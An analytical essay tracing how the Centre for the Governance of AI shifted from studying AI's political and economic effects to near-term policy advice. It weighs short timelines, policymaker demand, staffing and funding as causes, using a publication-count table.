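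Work on near-term policy can also address these questions. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, include scenarios in which capital's share of American income rises, and discuss who should own capital, how to tax it, and how to support people who are laid off. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) accepts that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labor, the central problem will be to share the gains widely. This is a notable concession because Anthropic would presumably receive some of those gains, though it is easier to make before they arrive.

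In their defense, Bernardi and colleagues want risk assessments to consider the interests of everyone affected, and they present their framework as an aid to brainstorming, not a theory of politics. The criticism matters little for a rise in unemployment that ordinary insurance can handle, because voters and workers would still have the power to demand help, but it matters a great deal if labor's share of income collapses. Researchers could address part of the criticism without changing the definition of adaptation, by treating the loss of bargaining power as an impact in its own right and looking for remedies that a later government would find hard to reverse, such as constitutionally protected ownership rights.

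## Why GovAI's research moved towards near-term policy

Research on adaptation was part of a wider change at GovAI. In 2019 its researchers mainly studied how AI might affect politics, security and the world economy. By 2024 they mainly studied how AI companies should manage the risks of their most capable models, and how governments should regulate those companies.

### A count of publications

The table sorts the main publication lists in GovAI's annual reports for 2019, 2020, 2024 and 2025 by agenda topic. It follows four rules:

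- Only papers, chapters, theses and reports on the main lists count. Opinion articles, blog posts, policy submissions and anything else that GovAI lists separately do not.
- Each work counts once, in the first of the four years that includes it. This removes five conference papers from the 2020 list and a repeated entry from the 2024 list.
- Each work goes under the topic closest to its main subject, judging by its title and GovAI's summary. General overviews of AI risk or governance go under "other".
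- Doubtful cases appear after a plus sign.

| Agenda topic | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms of government, surveillance and persuasion (4.1) | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 |
| Jobs and inequality (4.2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 1 |
| Public opinion (4.3) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 + 1 |
| World economy and state control of AI (5, 6.2) | 1 + 3 | 2 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 |
| Values, institutions and visions (7–9) | 2 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 2 | 1 |
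| All political and economic topics | 5 + 4 | 4 + 2 | 2 + 4 | 4 + 2 |
| Other | 2 | 6 | 23 | 22 |
| Total | 11 | 12 | 29 | 28 |

The clear cases fell from 45% of the total in 2019 to 33% in 2020 and 7% in 2024, then rose to 14% in 2025. With every doubtful case included, the figures are 82%, 50%, 21% and 21%. The share fell either way, but the size of the fall depends a good deal on the doubtful cases.

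GovAI's 2019 list includes four of these: a chapter on China's AI ambitions, a paper on training AI with less data (which could affect market concentration, among other things), a paper on whether publishing AI research helps people misuse it, and Nick Bostrom's paper on technologies that could devastate civilization. The 2020 list includes two more, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and a paper on companies' intellectual property. It also includes four papers on subjects that have little to do with AI, such as women's suffrage and war. Without those four, the clear cases would be half of that year's total.

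The doubtful cases for 2024 are *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* and three other papers, on chips and export controls, who takes part in AI governance worldwide, and international scientific assessments. For 2025 they are the trial of AI in legal work and a survey of local American officials.

GovAI kept publishing on the agenda's political and economic questions but added a great deal of other work. It listed five publications clearly on these questions in 2019 and four in 2025, while its total rose from 11 to 28. It had 7 core researchers in 2019 and 17 people on its research team by the end of 2025, so these questions got a smaller part of its attention.

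Most of the additional work concerns AI developers and their products. Of the 22 works under "other" in 2025, ten deal with assessing, managing or regulating the risks of AI models, and seven with AI agents.

The count gives equal weight to a doctoral thesis and a short paper, and many of the later works have only one or two GovAI contributors. It also leaves out the years in between, such as 2021, when GovAI listed four publications under the heading "Economics of AI", including a guide to how transformative AI might affect growth, wages and the labor share.

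### From mapping the field to giving advice

Soon after publishing the agenda, Dafoe added policy to its three original groups of questions. His 2019 slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, define policy as turning long-term goals into "concrete near-term policy actions". His example seems to have been the windfall clause. The slides also list job displacement, surveillance, global oligopolies and tax law among the political challenges from near-term AI, so GovAI could move towards near-term policy without dropping those subjects.

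The following year he made a case for breadth in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, an essay on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute. He described three ways to picture advanced AI:

- as one or a few superintelligent agents
- as a varied "ecology" of many AI systems and services
- as a general purpose technology, like electricity

People who expect the first, especially if it arrives soon and improves itself rapidly, have reason to concentrate on the few groups likely to build it. In the other two, the danger arises in many more situations, and existing institutions have more influence on the outcome. Dafoe took all three seriously and was very uncertain about which would matter most, so he wanted a "broad and diverse portfolio" of research. He counted inequality, labor displacement and authoritarianism among the possible paths to existential catastrophe.

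He also estimated that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than its published answers, such as the expertise, reputation and contacts that researchers build up. His analogy was the failed attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, but nobody could have written a useful treaty that far ahead, because the negotiations depended on personalities, secrets and quarrels that nobody could foresee. At such a moment, it helps to have experts on many subjects whom the people in charge already trust. This is an argument for studying a wide range of questions, but also for getting to know policymakers.

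One reader of the essay asked why a single field should cover both secret projects to build superintelligence and policies to protect equality. Another replied that researchers would probably specialize once they knew which problems were most pressing. GovAI did specialize, but it is debatable whether anyone knew by then which problems were most pressing.

### Leaving Oxford and starting a policy team

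GovAI grew out of a research group started at Yale in 2016 and an Oxford program started in 2017. It left Oxford in 2021 because DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior role. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* (2021), the university would not let him hold both positions, and GovAI's status as an Oxford research center depended on his position there. Its staff had already considered setting up a nonprofit, which would involve less administration and give them more freedom to try new activities.

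Ben Garfinkel became acting director and Dafoe became president. Garfinkel wrote in the report for 2021 that GovAI's basic mission had not changed, but that independence gave it more flexibility in hiring and planning. He intended to explore doing more to develop policy and build up the field.

The clearest statement of the change came in August 2022, when GovAI announced a policy team. Markus Anderljung, who led it, wrote that the field needed more rigorous work on what governments and AI labs should do "in the next few years" to prepare for advanced AI. The team planned to pursue only a few subjects at a time and started with three:

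- **Computing power:** whether governments can use access to AI chips to monitor or restrict what developers build.
- **Corporate governance:** how AI companies should manage risk, and how their boards should supervise them.
- **Regulation:** which rules for existing AI would also help with more advanced systems.

The near-term policy work had a long-term purpose. Anderljung wrote that the team would work "from a long-run perspective", and one of its methods was to start from a desirable future, such as an effective treaty on AI, and work back to what governments should do now. The main change was from studying how AI would affect politics to advising particular institutions on what to do.

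In his chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, also from 2022, Dafoe still argued that the field should be broad because its challenges are, and that the missing pieces of any one problem could come from many disciplines. He thought it unhelpful to set people who study present harms against people who study extreme risks, since they often need the same research and policies. He recommended "scalable governance", meaning solutions to current problems that will also help with extreme ones later.

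The work of Anderljung's team fits that last recommendation well, because a regulator who learns to inspect today's models will be better prepared for more dangerous ones. But a tax system that can collect money from AI companies would also be scalable in this sense, so the recommendation doesn't explain why GovAI chose computing power and corporate governance over tax. The chapter is about the whole field, however, which can stay broad even if one organization specializes.

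By 2024 the policy team's subjects had become GovAI's main ones. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists risk management, computing power and the regulation of frontier AI (the most capable models) as core research areas. It lists the economics of AI as an "emerging" area, even though Dafoe had included the subject in the 2018 agenda. GovAI also had a lead for economics, Anton Korinek, in March 2022, according to its announcement of an online course.

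GovAI's stated mission also changed. In the report for 2021, Garfinkel described GovAI as building "a global research community" to help humanity through the transition. Three years later he wrote that its mission was to help institutions make better decisions about AI.

### Wider economic work in 2025

Economic questions got more attention again in 2025. Besides its main publications, GovAI lists eight other outputs for that year, and five of them concern the labor market, exports, sharing AI wealth or sharing AI's benefits between countries. Counting these shorter pieces would show a stronger recovery than the table does.

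GovAI planned to expand its economics team in 2026. It also planned research on how states use AI, including in the military. That research could lead back to Dafoe's questions about surveillance and repression, on which GovAI published nothing clearly relevant in 2024 or 2025, or it could stay within defense policy. GovAI warned that its priorities might change during the year.

Any explanation of the change therefore has to account for a partial return as well as a decline.

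### Do short timelines justify the change?

Dafoe wrote in the agenda that its questions about domestic politics are "generally less relevant to short timelines", and gave human-level AI within ten years as an example. By that standard, someone who expects human-level AI that soon should spend less time on inequality, surveillance and public opinion.

He didn't explain why, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Automation changes elections and welfare states slowly, as people lose work, change their views and vote for different parties. If human-level AI arrives first, most of those changes will come too late to affect how people build it. Slow changes also take years to study, so the research may come too late as well. Dafoe's 2020 essay adds that in a fast scenario a few developers matter most, and researchers should concentrate on helping them.

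Recent forecasts make this argument more pressing. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project predicted that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. Its forecasters put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The ten-year period that Dafoe gave as an example ends in August 2028, so human-level AI could well arrive within it.

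However, Dafoe attached the qualification only to section 4 of the agenda, on domestic politics. That section includes some of his points about global monopolies, redistribution and tax competition, so the argument applies to those too. He didn't extend it to his later sections on the world economy, state control of AI research, and values and institutions, so short timelines alone can't justify neglecting those topics.

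Another good reply, on domestic politics itself, is that fast change makes concentrated power more urgent. Americans will vote in five presidential elections if AI takes 20 years to transform the economy, but they may not vote in any if it takes two. Courts and legislatures would also have less time to respond, while a small group with exclusive access to the best systems could act immediately. The scenarios in *AI-Enabled Coups* don't depend on decades of rising inequality.

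Dafoe recognized a version of this problem in 2020. He wrote that even with a single superintelligent system, its developer would have to decide how to control it and how to share the wealth it produced. He called this the problem of constitution design, because the answer would amount to a constitution. It combines the agenda's questions about power and distribution, which a shorter timeline leaves less time to answer.

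Short timelines affect how long a study can take. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the important decisions will come within two years, and otherwise they will come in ten. A five-year study of how job loss changes voting has a 40% chance of being ready in time. A six-month study of who should be able to give orders to a company's most capable AI will be ready in either case. If the chance of an early decision rises to 90%, the long study's chance of being ready falls to 10%, while the short one will still be ready. Researchers with short timelines should therefore prefer quick studies, but many of those concern political power.

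There is little evidence that short timelines caused GovAI's move towards near-term policy. In the agenda, Dafoe cited a survey in which the typical AI researcher thought there was about a 10% chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within a decade, and a 25% chance within two. In the handbook chapter, the corresponding figures for broadly human-level AI were 8% and 22%. The surveys are not quite comparable, but they give no sign that expected timelines had shortened by 2022. GovAI also announced its policy team four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and did not give shorter timelines as a reason. Its staff may have held more radical views in private, but short timelines look more like an argument for the change than its cause.

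### Requests from governments and companies

There is much better evidence that demand from policymakers contributed to the shift. When GovAI announced that it was leaving Oxford, a staff member wrote in the comments that its research had offered more concrete advice over the previous one or two years. The staff member explained that the field was maturing, policymakers increasingly wanted to regulate AI, and some of GovAI's people wanted to do policy-relevant work.

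This was a year before GovAI formed its policy team and well before ChatGPT was released, so the later surge of public interest can't have started the change. GovAI had already responded to a US government request on AI standards in 2019 and a European Commission consultation in 2020. Governments were asking for advice early on, though much less than they did later.

By 2024, specific decisions were shaping much of GovAI's research. At a summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to write safety frameworks that set limits on the risks they would accept and explained how they would stay within them. GovAI designed a rubric for grading these frameworks and commented on drafts for some of the companies. It also organized a conference on the frameworks with Britain's AI Security Institute, and researchers presented 51 papers there. Anderljung became a vice-chair in the drafting of a European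 code of practice for the most capable models. Garfinkel wrote that demand for GovAI's work had never been greater.

Demand from policymakers can also explain why economics returned. In 2024 GovAI worked mainly with Britain and the European Union, and spent comparatively little time on American policymakers. In 2025 it hired two researchers to inform American policy and opened a fellowship in Washington. That year it wrote about the Department of Labor's planned research hub, exports and the cost of data centers, which were all subjects American officials cared about.

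Research that follows demand will tend to neglect the questions that are most awkward for those in power, including many of the agenda's questions about domestic politics. A company may ask how to measure whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, and an official may want better employment data. But a company is unlikely to ask whether it has become too powerful, and few governments ask outsiders how to limit government surveillance.

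### Changes in staff and funding

The publication lists suggest that a few people account for much of what GovAI studies. Dafoe is a named author of 15 of the 23 works counted for 2019 and 2020. His name doesn't appear in the lists for 2024 and 2025, although some entries there don't name every author.

The policy team began with Anderljung, Lennart Heim (a specialist in computing power) and Jonas Schuett (a specialist in corporate governance). Of the 29 works counted for 2024, 22 have at least one of them as an author. GovAI presumably chose specialists in subjects it already considered important, so their arrival isn't a separate cause of the move towards near-term policy. But their expertise then kept the research on those subjects.

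Economics has depended on even fewer people. Korinek co-wrote all four publications under that heading in 2021. Sam Manning, a later GovAI researcher, wrote or co-wrote all five of the shorter pieces on economic questions in 2025. He also wrote or co-wrote the study of firms' exposure to AI, the trial of legal work and the paper on benefit sharing. With so few economists, GovAI can seem to drop a subject or return to it when one person leaves or starts a new project.

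Dafoe's move to DeepMind raised a different concern. A reader of the 2021 announcement worried that GovAI would have a conflict of interest over regulation because one of its leaders worked for an AI company, and rules for AI could lower the share price of DeepMind's parent company. GovAI replied that it would continue to study regulation and that people with a clear conflict would withdraw from the relevant decision. It went on to publish much more about regulating AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of this concern. Dafoe left the board in 2024.

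Funding made GovAI's expansion possible. It raised $3.8 million around the time it became independent, and spent $6.07 million in 2024 and $11.9 million in 2025. But its largest known supporter, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), doesn't seem to have caused the move towards near-term policy, because it funded both the earlier and the later work. It is among the funders in the reports for 2019, 2020, 2021, 2024 and 2025.

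Other funders did change. The European Research Council supported GovAI in 2020, but GovAI names no academic funder in its reports for 2021, 2024 or 2025. Leaving a university may have given its researchers less reason to write for academic journals and more reason to show donors that decision-makers used their work. But GovAI hasn't published the terms of its grants, and there is no direct evidence that donors asked it to drop any topic.

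### Did other groups take over the questions?

GovAI could reasonably leave a subject to others better placed to study it, and in two cases its work helped start a separate organization or program. GovAI says the windfall clause inspired the Shared Prosperity Initiative at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit of companies and civil society groups. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* led to a $15 million foundation for research on cooperation. Work on both subjects continued outside GovAI, but GovAI has not said that this is why it published less on them.

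More groups now work on jobs and power. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) announced a new AI and Future of Work Unit to produce more rigorous research with better data. *Acceleration is not a strategy* (2026), from the British think tank IPPR, lists earlier IPPR papers on AI and work and on "the new politics of AI". Data & Society (2026), an American research institute, proposes a research program on four trends: "weaponized efficiency", institutional capture, the erosion of occupations, and racial and structural inequality. It argues that labor questions are central to AI policy and that narrow safeguards do too little for workers.

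These projects are too recent to explain decisions GovAI made between 2021 and 2024. Economists were already studying automation in 2018, and Dafoe still put it in the agenda. The new work also doesn't mean GovAI can safely leave the subject. The British unit exists partly because there isn't yet enough evidence to answer many of the questions that matter most for policy, and Data & Society is still proposing its program. Most research on AI and work is also about how workers will fare, whereas Dafoe wanted to know whether changes in work and wealth could lead to the loss of democracy.
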